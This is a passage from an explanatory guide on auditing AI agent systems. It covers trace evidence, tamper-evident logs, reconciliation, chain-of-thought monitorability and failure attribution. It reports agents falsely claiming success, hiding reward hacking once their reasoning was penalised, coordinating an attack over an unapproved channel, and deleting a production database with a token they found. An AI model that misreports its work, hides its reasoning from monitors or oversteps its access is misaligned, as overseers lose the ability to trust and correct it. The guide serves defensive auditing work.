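If the tracing software worked correctly and captured tool arguments, and nobody altered the record, the trace establishes that the recorded calls took place with those arguments. It also establishes which operation started which. For the refund, it establishes that the payments agent's software sent the provider a request for $4,800, and that the orchestrator's software had started that agent. The auditor needs the provider's records to determine whether the money arrived.

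The trace shows that the payments agent received the figure $4,800 in the handoff, but not that the agent relied on the handoff, because it might have found the same figure in a shared note and used that. Wang and colleagues label a path along which content could have travelled as a "candidate" link, unless the record separately contains a judgement about whether the evidence supports the claim. A matching figure in two spans makes reliance more likely, but only a rerun with a different handoff could test it.

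A trace also doesn't prove that nothing else happened. Some companies record traffic at a gateway, a program through which agents send requests to models and tools. Boyu Wang points out that such a trace misses tools that run inside the application and any call that bypasses the gateway. For example, if the payments agent can run code, it could contact the payment provider from a script that nobody has set up to produce spans. Tools that watch programs from the operating system can catch some of these calls. In October 2026, OpenTelemetry released version 1.0.0 of one such tool for Linux that works without changes to a program's source code.

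The absence of spans is also ambiguous. As OpenTelemetry (2026) noted in a November blog post, an empty dashboard may mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. If a script sent a second refund while the tracing software was down, the trace would look the same as if there had been only one. The auditor could find the second refund only in a record outside the trace, such as the provider's list of transfers.

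## Checking that the record is accurate and complete

A trace is only as reliable as the record behind it, which can fail in three ways. Someone may change the record after the run, the software may write a false entry, or an event may never be recorded. Each failure needs its own check. Evidence integrity, one of the five auditability conditions, covers only changes made after the run, and so do the hash chains and signatures that companies often offer as proof of a sound audit trail.

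### Hash chains

A hash function converts a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, changing one character gives a completely different one, and the function's designers aim to make it impossible in practice to find two texts with the same code. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry covers both the entry and the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ)

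Here eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its hash, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for a separate server that decides which actions agents may take, builds its log this way. Each row stores its number, the previous row's hash and its own hash.

Suppose the refund company chains its seven log entries, and an employee later changes the $4,800 in entry 3 to $480. An auditor who recomputes the hash of entry 3 gets a code that differs from the stored one. The employee could replace the stored hash too, but the new hash wouldn't match the old one recorded in entry 4. Correcting entry 4 changes its hash, which breaks the link to entry 5, so to hide the edit the employee has to recompute every hash from entry 3 to entry 7. Deleting an entry from the middle or swapping two entries also breaks the chain.

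But anyone who can overwrite the rest of the log can recompute five hashes in well under a second and produce a new chain with no breaks.

### Signatures and outside copies

With digital signatures, the logging software signs each entry with a private key, so the employee would need that key to rewrite the chain. An auditor checks the signatures with the matching public key, which cannot produce new ones. A keyed hash gives similar protection, but the auditor needs the same secret key as the software and could use it to forge entries.

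*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested whether a chain of keyed hashes could reveal tampering in logs of ten entries. The test changed a field, deleted a middle entry, swapped two entries, replaced a hash with a random one, and forged an entry while adjusting the next one to match. The check detected all 500 attempts, 100 of each kind, as expected from the design when the person tampering doesn't have the key.

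If the employee instead deletes entries 6 and 7, the last two in the refund log, which record the approval and the payment, the first five entries still form a valid chain with valid signatures. To detect this, the company can regularly deposit the latest hash and the number of entries with an outside party, such as its accountants. A log of five entries then wouldn't match a deposit that lists seven. The deposit would also expose a rewrite by someone with the private key, because the new chain would end in a different hash. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) points out that this protection doesn't cover entries added since the last deposit. A company that makes a deposit every hour could therefore lose up to an hour of entries without anyone noticing.

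| Protection | What it exposes | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | A change, deletion or swap, unless someone recomputes all the later hashes | A rewrite of the chain; a missing end |
| Hash chain with signatures | A rewrite by anyone without the private key | A rewrite by someone with the key; a missing end |
| The same, with the latest hash and entry count held by an outside party | Any change to entries from before the deposit, even by someone with the key | Changes to entries added since the last deposit |

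Erasing a customer's name from a chained entry would change the entry and break the chain. *aiAuthZ* stores the sensitive content separately in encrypted form and chains only a hash of it, so the company can erase the content and the chain still verifies.

Signing records needn't add much delay either. Nian and colleagues report that their Aegis guardrail added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each tool call, including the policy check and a signed, chained record, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Yet Wang and colleagues found no mention of signing or similar protection in the descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed.

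### Why a valid chain can still mislead

A valid hash chain shows that nobody has changed an entry since the software hashed it, but it can't show that the entry was true. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and making aider's software write false records. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced, and the chain verified in all 28.

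Signing doesn't expose omissions either. Zhao's argument about different runs that leave the same record also applies here. If the refund company writes all the records itself, it could make one extra, unapproved refund and never log it. That month's entries, signatures and outside deposits could be the same as if every refund had complied.

In Zhao's example of a firm whose agent emails documents, the signature on the agent's log is valid and the log lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's record shows that the fourth email went out, but the auditor needs another record to establish who sent it.

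Careful reading often misses alterations to a record, so it is a poor substitute for checking against an outside record. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 agent records and asked three models whether anyone had altered them. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Three people also read each record, and a majority of them flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. These figures apply to careful changes, because the researchers used only alterations that a strong model could not pick out even with the original beside them.

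### Ranking sources by independence from the agent

To find out whether an entry is true, an auditor needs a source that the agent didn't write. The sources for a typical run, from most to least independent, are:

1. the state of the outside system, such as the customer's account balance;
2. records from a gateway or provider that the agent cannot edit, such as the payment provider's list of transfers;
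3. instrumented spans, which the software around the agent writes;
4. the agent's own report.

A log on a screen may belong at the bottom of this list. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent operates a web browser and describes its actions in text beside it. One participant asked for a pizza and then added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser in the same window showed the cart's actual state, with only two items.

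Agents often report success when they have failed. Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined email, calendar and payment tasks in which a program checked each app's final state. Agents recorded a status in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of those (76%) the status was "success". Newer models seem to do better, although the tasks are not comparable. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where models such as OpenAI's Astra write code to control robots, agents reported success in 15.0% to 34.2% of failed attempts.

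These tests concern only whether the task succeeded, but a report can also be wrong about the details. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the record of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Agents also leave facts out of their reports. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), coding agents could supply 93.6% of the facts about a task's state when asked, but their reports contained enough to recover only 52.0%.

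*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) compares several kinds of evidence on the same runs. Agents using seven models had to copy a file to another storage site or delete it from every site within 30 seconds. A separate program read the state of the storage service every three seconds to determine whether they had succeeded. The table shows how many failures someone relying on each kind of evidence would have accepted as successes. For the runs in the middle column, the researchers slowed transfers so that no copy could arrive in time.

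| Evidence | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Failed copies accepted, with slowed transfers (of 56) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 21 | 37 | 12 |
| Records of calls and service health | 14 | 47 | 11 |
| One look at the service's state when the agent reported | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The state of the service was the best evidence in every column, though the test favours it because the researchers defined success by repeated readings of that state. The ranking of the call records and the agents' own reports varied. With slowed transfers, the call records were worse, because every call succeeded and the service looked healthy even though the files had not arrived. A record of a successful call establishes that the service accepted a request, so an auditor who needs to know the result has to check it directly.

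Checking the state once still missed more than half of the failed deletions, so it matters when the auditor checks and what they check. Agents had also checked something before making 20 of the 21 false reports about copies. In five cases, the agent took the successful submission of a transfer job as proof that the file had arrived, and in four it read the total size of a folder instead of the size of the file. In six, it found nothing at the destination and reported success anyway.

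A gateway record, which captures the traffic between a model and the software around an agent, has a similar limit. Dai and colleagues built a case in which this software changed the output of a failed test to a pass before sending it to the model. The gateway record contained the false result because that was what the software had sent. A record of the programs that ran on the machine exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because it included a code showing that the test had failed. It raised no false alarms in 14 normal runs.

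Several records may also agree because they share a source. In the refund case, the payment request, the approval and the provider's list of transfers all show $4,800, but all three took that figure from the orchestrator's handoff. Their agreement is strong evidence that the company paid $4,800, but it isn't evidence that the company owed that amount, so the auditor has to check the order database.

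### Reconciling the trace with an outside record

Reconciliation means matching two lists entry by entry to find what each one lacks. Suppose the refund company's payments agent sends money and its records agent looks up past payments, both through one gateway to the payment provider. The gateway recorded 1,240 calls in March, but the traces contain only 1,212.

The gateway recorded 1,240 calls and the traces contain 1,212, a difference of 28. The auditor should still match the calls one by one, using an identifier that appears in both records, because the difference would also be 28 if the traces lacked 40 of the gateway's calls and contained 12 that the gateway never received. Those 12 could be false entries or requests that failed before reaching the gateway. If every traced call has a match and 28 gateway calls have no trace, the traces lack 28/1,240, or 2.3%, of the gateway's calls.

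How much this matters depends on which calls are missing, so the auditor sorts the 28 by agent, time, outcome and attempt number. If they look like a random selection, the remaining 97.7% still give a fair picture of a typical call. But suppose all 28 are retries by the payments agent, and the gateway shows that this agent made 40 retries in total. The traces then contain only 12 of its retries, so 70% are missing, whereas losing 28 calls at random would have removed only about one. These retries make up 1.0% of the calls in the traces (12 of 1,212), but their true share is 3.2% (40 of 1,240).

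The gap is therefore systematic, and findings about the payments agent are unreliable. The missing retries are where an auditor would expect to find duplicate payments or attempts to get around the guardrail. Findings about the records agent's look-ups may still be sound.

Missing calls also limit what the auditor can conclude about the whole month. If 6 of the traced calls broke a rule, and the gateway's entries are too brief to show whether the 28 missing calls did, the true number of calls that broke a rule is between 6 and 34, or 0.5% to 2.7% of all calls.

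Real software produces records with systematic gaps. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered agent records with a record kept outside the agent's software, and found 33 with gaps or errors that would mislead a reader. Nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent, which discards replies containing several tool calls. The overall rate of 9% is therefore a poor estimate for either SWE-agent or the other four programs.

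The same researchers tested reconciliation as a way to detect altered records. They checked each agent record for items missing from it and for items with no counterpart in the outside record. On 84 runs for which they had fixed the matching rules beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the search for items with no counterpart flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. An earlier test found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when the researchers applied the exceptions they had listed in advance. Most of those false alarms occurred because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so it didn't appear in the outside record of model traffic. An auditor needs to know about such differences before treating every mismatch as suspicious.

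Each outside entry should also match only one passage in the record. Dai and colleagues gave a model the matching rules and asked it to insert false passages that the comparison would miss. The model failed in all 65 attempts with new text but succeeded in all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record, because the rules let two passages match one outside entry. After the researchers allowed each outside entry to match only once, the comparison caught all 50 attempts in the next round. In the refund company's books, the same flaw would let two logged refunds match a single transfer.

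### What an auditor can recover when logs are lost

If the company loses its logs, copies held by other organisations are the best replacement. The payment provider will have a list of transfers, and the model supplier may have stored the model calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved one supplier's copies of all 708 model calls from the same 84 runs. Every copy was identical to their outside record, and comparing the agents' records with the copies gave the same findings as comparing them with the outside record. They checked only one supplier, and others may not store calls or may delete them sooner.

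Sometimes only the agents' final text survives, for example because someone pasted it into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents implicit execution tracing, a method that lets an auditor estimate which agent wrote each part of such a text. A language model writes by scoring every possible next token and using the scores to choose one. The method changes these scores slightly, so that each agent is more likely to choose certain tokens. Each agent has a secret key, which determines those tokens in combination with the preceding text, so the pattern keeps changing. In tests on arithmetic and school maths problems, these changes to the scores made no clear difference to the agents' accuracy.

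The auditor has a register of the agents' keys. For each token j and agent a, the software calculates a number xⱼ(a), which measures how well the token fits that agent's pattern. It then averages these numbers over a window of w tokens, starting at position t:

f(t, a) = (1/w) × [xₜ(a) + xₜ₊₁(a) + … + xₜ₊w₋₁(a)]

A single token is almost no evidence of which agent wrote it, because any agent might have chosen it. Over many tokens, the average score stays near zero for agents that didn't write the passage and rises above zero for the one that did. The software splits the text where the leading agent's margin shifts and assigns each segment to the agent with the highest score. A window of 64 tokens worked best, so the method suits paragraphs better than a single figure such as "$4,800".

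In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. A statistical method that used only the unmarked text reached 72.9% to 76.6%, so the marks added between 5 and 12 percentage points.

Knowing who wrote each passage helps less with finding the agent that caused a failure. In a separate test on failed runs, a model that read the marked transcripts with the agents' names included identified the right agent in 33% to 54% of cases, depending on how it searched. When the researchers removed the names and used the marks to restore them, accuracy fell to 21.5% to 24.5%. Without the marks it was 0% to 4%, a very weak baseline because every agent in those transcripts had the same label.

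The company must install the method before the run because it can't mark existing text. It also needs control over how the model chooses tokens, which many companies that use a model through an outside supplier don't have. Rewriting the text weakens the marks, and translating it into Chinese and back reduced token accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. The researchers assumed honest agents and did not test deliberate attempts to remove or forge the marks. Even when the method works, it shows only which agent wrote the text. For the refund, it might identify the agent that wrote a paragraph confirming the payment, but it couldn't establish that the money left the account or that a reviewer approved it.

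## Reading what agents say about their own reasons

Knowing which agent wrote a passage doesn't explain why that agent acted as it did, so an auditor will probably look for reasons in the agents' own text. The refund run could produce three kinds of such text. The first is any reasoning the orchestrator generated before writing the handoff, such as "this customer buys in lots of ten, so the total is $4,800". The second is the handoff itself, which is a message to another agent. The third is the explanation the orchestrator gives if an employee asks, after the overpayment comes to light, why it wrote $4,800.

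All three are declared records, so none of them proves what the agent's reasons were. The reasoning could have affected the amount, because it became part of the model's input for everything it wrote next, but the later explanation came too late to do so.

### How researchers test written reasoning

Many current models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer or call a tool. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. They can't read that computation directly, so they usually ask a model the same questions with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model chooses that answer much more often with the hint, the hint influenced it, and the researchers count how often the written reasoning mentions the hint.

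Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) made this test widely known. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched its answer to match a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only one time in four on average, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). Later researchers planted things other than hints. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses instructions that reward wrong answers. It also uses remembered facts about a user that can sway a recommendation, which are similar to the false note in the refund case.

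*Lie to Me* (2026) found that model families differed widely in how often their reasoning acknowledged hints. In every family, the reasoning acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. Models also acknowledged hints in their reasoning and then left them out of the answer, so a company that saves only its agents' final messages loses the more informative text. It may be unable to save the full reasoning, because some suppliers give customers only a summary.

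Hint tests check for one kind of unfaithfulness, in which a model writes a plausible justification for an answer it had already reached. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe two other kinds. In one, a model may need to write text to compute its answer, even though the text doesn't describe the computation. Researchers test for this by altering the reasoning and checking whether performance falls as expected. In the other, the exact wording may carry hidden content, which researchers test for by paraphrasing the text and checking whether the model does worse.

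Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, turn the planted-item test into a score. Let p₁ be the probability of a particular answer when the item is present and p₀ the probability when it is absent. Then

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the minimum share of those answers that the item influenced. This assumes that, with the item present, the model reaches the answer for other reasons no more often than it does without the item. If the reasoning acknowledges the influence in a share m of those answers, the score is m/R, with a maximum of 1.

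Suppose the refund company reruns the orchestrator's step 100 times with the false note and 100 times without it. The figure $4,800 appears in the handoff in 50 of the runs with the note and 10 of the runs without it, so R is (0.5 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.8, and the note influenced at least 40 of the 50. If the reasoning mentions the note in only 10 of the 50, m is 0.2 and the score is 0.25. These numbers describe the orchestrator's general tendency, but an auditor is usually investigating a single run. Bürger and colleagues stress that such figures can't establish whether the note influenced a particular response.

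### Why silence is weak evidence

Training can make a model's reasoning less informative without fixing its behaviour. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, proposed reading models' reasoning to catch reward hacking, which is getting a good grade by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. According to Naru News's summary of OpenAI's research from that year, penalising a model for what it wrote in its reasoning made it cheat less but didn't stop it, and the model no longer mentioned cheating there.

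Google later did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there would have been 126 by the end, and the number unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Mentions would have fallen from about 89 to about 80, so anyone counting only those would have concluded that the model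 was improving.

This was a small run that Google didn't use for any production model, so the percentages may not apply to Gemini 4 Argon itself. The explanation is fairly secure, though, because Google also did a similar run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, and in that run the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

A short calculation gives a sense of how much silence is worth. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in 20% of runs, and its reasoning never mentions a shortcut that it didn't take. If u is the share of shortcuts that go unmentioned, then

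P(shortcut | silence) = 0.2u / (0.2u + 0.8).

| Share unmentioned (u) | Where the figure comes from | Chance of a shortcut, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | Start of Google's run | 2.7% |
| 36.4% | End of Google's run | 8.3% |
| 75% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for hints | 15.8% |

Silence cuts the chance of a shortcut from 20% to under 3% in the top row but barely changes it in the bottom row. An auditor who has only the refund trace doesn't know u for this orchestrator and this kind of mistake, so can't tell which row applies.

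Even a developer who never penalises the reasoning can end up near the bottom of the table. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that a badly specified reward can reduce what the reasoning reveals. It also notes a concern that grading only the output may affect the reasoning, because the same model writes both.

### When reasoning does reveal misbehaviour

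Agents nevertheless write down a lot of their misbehaviour. Even at the end of Google's run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. Naru News reports that OpenAI's 2025 research compared two monitors on one trick, in which a model quit the tests early so that they appeared to pass. The monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of cases, and the one that also read its reasoning caught 95%.

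OpenAI makes a similar case about a 2026 incident in which its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. This is much weaker evidence than the 95%, because it is the company's own estimate of how a safeguard it wasn't using would have performed.

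In theory, a model's reasoning should also be revealing because the model can do only so much computation before it writes the next token. If a task is hard enough, the model can't easily succeed without writing out intermediate steps. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which models had to solve difficult science problems while making their reasoning look as if it concerned a different subject. Another model tried to detect the real subject. The study found that reasoning is more faithful when a model needs it to complete the task.

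Bürger and colleagues found an important exception, in which models needed their reasoning to reach an answer but the reasoning left out factors that influenced it. They gave open models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families hard prediction tasks, including a medical diagnosis. They counted reasoning as necessary only if the model gave the answer less than 1% of the time without it. Among correct diagnoses that met this test, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

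The two findings are compatible because a model can need written reasoning for a task without needing it for the part the auditor cares about. The orchestrator might need several paragraphs to work out whether the refund policy covers an order, while the false note changes the total in a single step that never appears in the text. Bürger and colleagues expect the reasoning to reveal an influence when the influence itself takes a long enough stretch of uninterrupted computation, but they haven't yet tested this. If they are right, reading the reasoning works better for finding a long plan, such as getting a payment past the guardrail in several stages, than for finding a quick bias. Their tasks were harmless and gave the models no reason to hide anything, so their results are only indirect evidence about deliberate concealment.

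The argument from necessity is weaker for the newest models, because they can do more without writing out their reasoning. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The range of tasks it can complete with no written reasoning has also "greatly expanded". Google says Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, but still legible and informative. The trend isn't uniform, since Anthropic's internal tests find less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models, though they still find some.

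Some models can also shape their reasoning on request, which they would need to do in order to hide something deliberately. OpenAI found this ability "substantially higher" in Astra than in two earlier models. Google judged Argon no better at it than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after allowing for the length of the reasoning, but Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher on this ability than any current model. A model that can hide something won't necessarily do so, and *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that the relationship between control over reasoning and monitorability varied with the test. An auditor should therefore look for test results that cover the model version in the trace and behaviour similar to that in question.

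In the refund case, reasoning that mentions lots of ten would be a useful lead. The auditor could look for the note in the orchestrator's input and then rerun the step without it. The auditor should run the same check even if the reasoning doesn't mention the note.

### What a message establishes

A message between agents shows what the sender sent, but not whether the receiver used it. A reply such as "Understood, I will pay the $4,800 you confirmed" is only the payments agent's statement about what it relied on. The trace supports the word "confirmed" only if it contains a tool call in which the orchestrator or the records agent checked the amount.

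A trace may not contain every message that agents exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face over several days through a shared message board that nobody had approved. About 700 agents took part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), and their developers had meant to isolate them from one another. An auditor who read only the approved handoffs would have missed the coordination. To find such a channel, an auditor also has to check what agents wrote to files, websites and shared storage.

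Agents may also convey information to one another that a human reader cannot see in the text.

Visible text can be hard to read too. Davies and Bearman note that when OpenAI published some subagents' reasoning from another case of misbehaviour, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the original. Such an interpretation is an inferred record, so an auditor who relies on one should keep the original text and have someone else interpret it independently.

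### Explanations after the event: the PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and no other agents were involved, so there were no handoffs to examine. The case is useful here because the company's founder, the hosting provider and the agent all gave accounts of it.

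The account from the provider, Railway, relies mostly on records from its own systems, which the agent didn't write. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that Railway received a valid request to delete a storage volume. The request used a token, a kind of password for software, that gave access to the customer's whole account. Railway's interface carried out the deletion immediately, although the same action on its website had a 48-hour delay. Railway had a reputation to protect, but its account includes unflattering details, and the founder published the same command.

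Jer Crane, the founder, describes what happened before the request in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a login credential, and it then found the token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token only to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could delete data. A full record of Cursor's tool calls could confirm that the agent searched for the token, but only Crane can say what Crane knew about the token's permissions.

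Crane was wrong to say in the post that the deletion had destroyed the backups and that the newest recoverable copy was three months old. Railway kept separate copies off site, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable on its website. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports Crane's announcement on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Crane had no apparent reason to invent the loss and had been using Railway's website, but the website didn't show which backups still existed.

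The two companies also disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to do this, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but the process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Both accept that this token could delete the volume, so the dispute is more about who was at fault than about what happened.

Crane then asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied with a long list of its own failings, which Crane called a confession and presented as "the agent on the record, in writing". An auditor can split the reply into separate claims and look for better evidence of each.

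| Claim in the agent's explanation | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | The full conversation and instructions |
| It didn't check the volume or read Railway's documentation | A complete record of its tool calls |
| It broke a rule in its instructions | The instructions, and a judgement about what they cover |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment | No ordinary record; reasoning from before the deletion would help |

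Crane writes that the rules the agent cited match Cursor's published instructions and the company's own. But the rule the agent quoted at length forbids destructive *git* commands, which change a project's saved code history, and the agent sent its deletion request to a hosting service. The deletion may well have broken the spirit of that rule, or another rule, but the agent's statement that it "violated every principle" doesn't establish this.

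The agent's claim that it guessed is the only one that would explain the deletion, and it is the hardest to check. A model generates an explanation from the text in its context, which by then included the deletion and Crane's question. It could therefore write a plausible account of guessing whether or not anything like a guess had led to the request. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* makes a similar point, asking why anyone would expect a chatbot that had just helped cause a major mistake to assign blame accurately.

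Railway's post has the same weakness when it discusses motives. Abdelwahab writes that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" towards fixing something else. Railway's records can show which request arrived and with which token, but not how the agent chose to send it.

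## Finding the step and the agent that caused a failure

An auditor can often identify the step where a run went wrong, and the agent that took it, even without knowing the agent's reasons. Researchers call this failure attribution. Developers want it mainly to learn what to repair. It isn't enough to decide who deserves blame, because that also depends on duties and authority.

### Three ways to define the cause

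The customer would have received the right refund if the orchestrator had copied the amount correctly at step 3, if the payments agent had checked the amount against the order at step 4, or if the reviewer had rejected the payment at step 6. Which step counts as the cause depends on the definition of "cause".

The usual definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues' *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). A step is a decisive error if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and the cause is the earliest decisive error. If τ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the run that would have followed a correction at step i, the cause is step

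i* = min { i : τ⁽ⁱ⁾ succeeds }.

In the refund run, steps 1 and 2 contain no errors. Correcting step 3, 4 or 6 would have prevented the overpayment. Step 3 is the earliest of these, so the orchestrator is the responsible agent.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. By their definition, a mistake isn't the cause if a later component is supposed to catch it. In their example, one agent makes up a fact and a verifier two steps later fails to catch it, so the cause is the verifier's step. In the refund run, the guardrail doesn't check amounts, but the human reviewer is supposed to. The cause is therefore step 6 if people count as components. If only software counts, the cause is step 3 again, because no later component is supposed to check the amount.

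Chen and colleagues also give a formal version, in which failure is inevitable once every feasible continuation of the run fails. Taken literally, this would put the cause very late in most runs, because a language model might happen to recover at almost any point. In practice, labelers have to rely on the agents' roles, and two who disagree about which agent should have made a check will choose different steps.

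*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) replaces the requirement for a single answer with a set of defensible answers, each with a reason. For the refund, one analyst might list steps 3, 4 and 6. Another might leave out step 4, arguing that a payments agent should pay what the orchestrator tells it to.

Some benchmarks label errors by other definitions. *DCFA* (2026) contrasts the decisive error with the labels in TRAIL, which cover every error in a run, and those in AgentErrorBench, which cover mistakes that cause further mistakes. An auditor who uses an attribution tool should find out which definition it follows. As with any other claim, the auditor should choose the definition before opening the record, because otherwise it would be easy to pick the one that gives the most convenient answer.

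### How often models find the step

Zhang and colleagues also built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. Software assembled the agent teams for 126 of the runs, which average 8.7 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a system with a fixed team of agents, and average 51.6 steps.

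The best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for identifying the step was right in 14.2%. Accuracy fell as the logs got longer. The figure for steps is no better than guessing. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a random choice finds the right step in 19.1% of the short runs and 4.2% of the long ones, which averages to about 14% over the benchmark.

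Chen and colleagues argued that incomplete logs make the cause of a failure harder to find. Who&When contains what the agents wrote, but not the full instructions and messages they received. The researchers estimated that a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause from such logs in at least 21% of the 184 cases.

They therefore built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three systems. One system, SWE-agent, is a single agent, but they treat its planning and tool use as separate components. Each run includes the input and output of every step, the tool calls, the agents' instructions and the system's code. Three experts labelled the failures. In the main test, a model could look up individual steps as needed and had the correct answer to the task, or the test results for programming tasks. It correctly identified the agent that caused the failure in 65.9% of runs and the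 step in 30.3%.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the test with parts of the record removed.

| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| The full record | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task, agents or system | 57% | 23% |
| No step inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Step outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Removing only the inputs from the record cut accuracy in identifying the failing step by more than a third. Because the runs and the method stayed the same, this is good evidence that causes are harder to find when inputs are missing. As in the refund case, a reader who sees only outputs can't tell a copying error from reliance on a false note.

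Even with the full record and the task's correct answer, the model found the right step in only about 30% of runs. Without the answer, it found the step in 26.1%. Someone auditing a refund can look up the correct amount in the order database, but someone auditing a research report or a travel plan may have no correct answer to look up.

Early mistakes were the hardest to find, at least in Magentic-One. The model found the decisive step 52% of the time when it fell in the last third of a run, 19% when it fell in the middle third, and 8% when it fell in the first. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan or a badly divided task may do no visible harm until much later. Such mistakes are common, since orchestrators and planners caused 18% to 29% of the failures in TraceElephant.

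Letting the model rerun parts of the system raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%, and agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%. The model picked up to three suspect steps, changed the input at each one to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake, and checked whether the next three steps improved. Chen and colleagues stopped the reruns after three steps because many corrected runs would have failed later for other reasons. The reruns could therefore show that a local mistake had gone away, but not that the correction would have saved the task, which the definition of a decisive error requires.

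### Do experts agree on the cause?

All these scores are valid only if the experts' labels are right, but experts often disagree. The people who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of cases.

For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues measured the experts' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Before the experts discussed their answers, alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. Researchers often treat 0.67 as the minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions, so agreement on the step was slightly too low. The experts then discussed the doubtful cases until they all agreed, which gave every run one label but doesn't show that another group would have settled on the same one. It is also unclear how the first round worked, because Chen and colleagues say the runs were divided evenly among the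 three experts, but alpha can only be calculated from runs that at least two people labelled.

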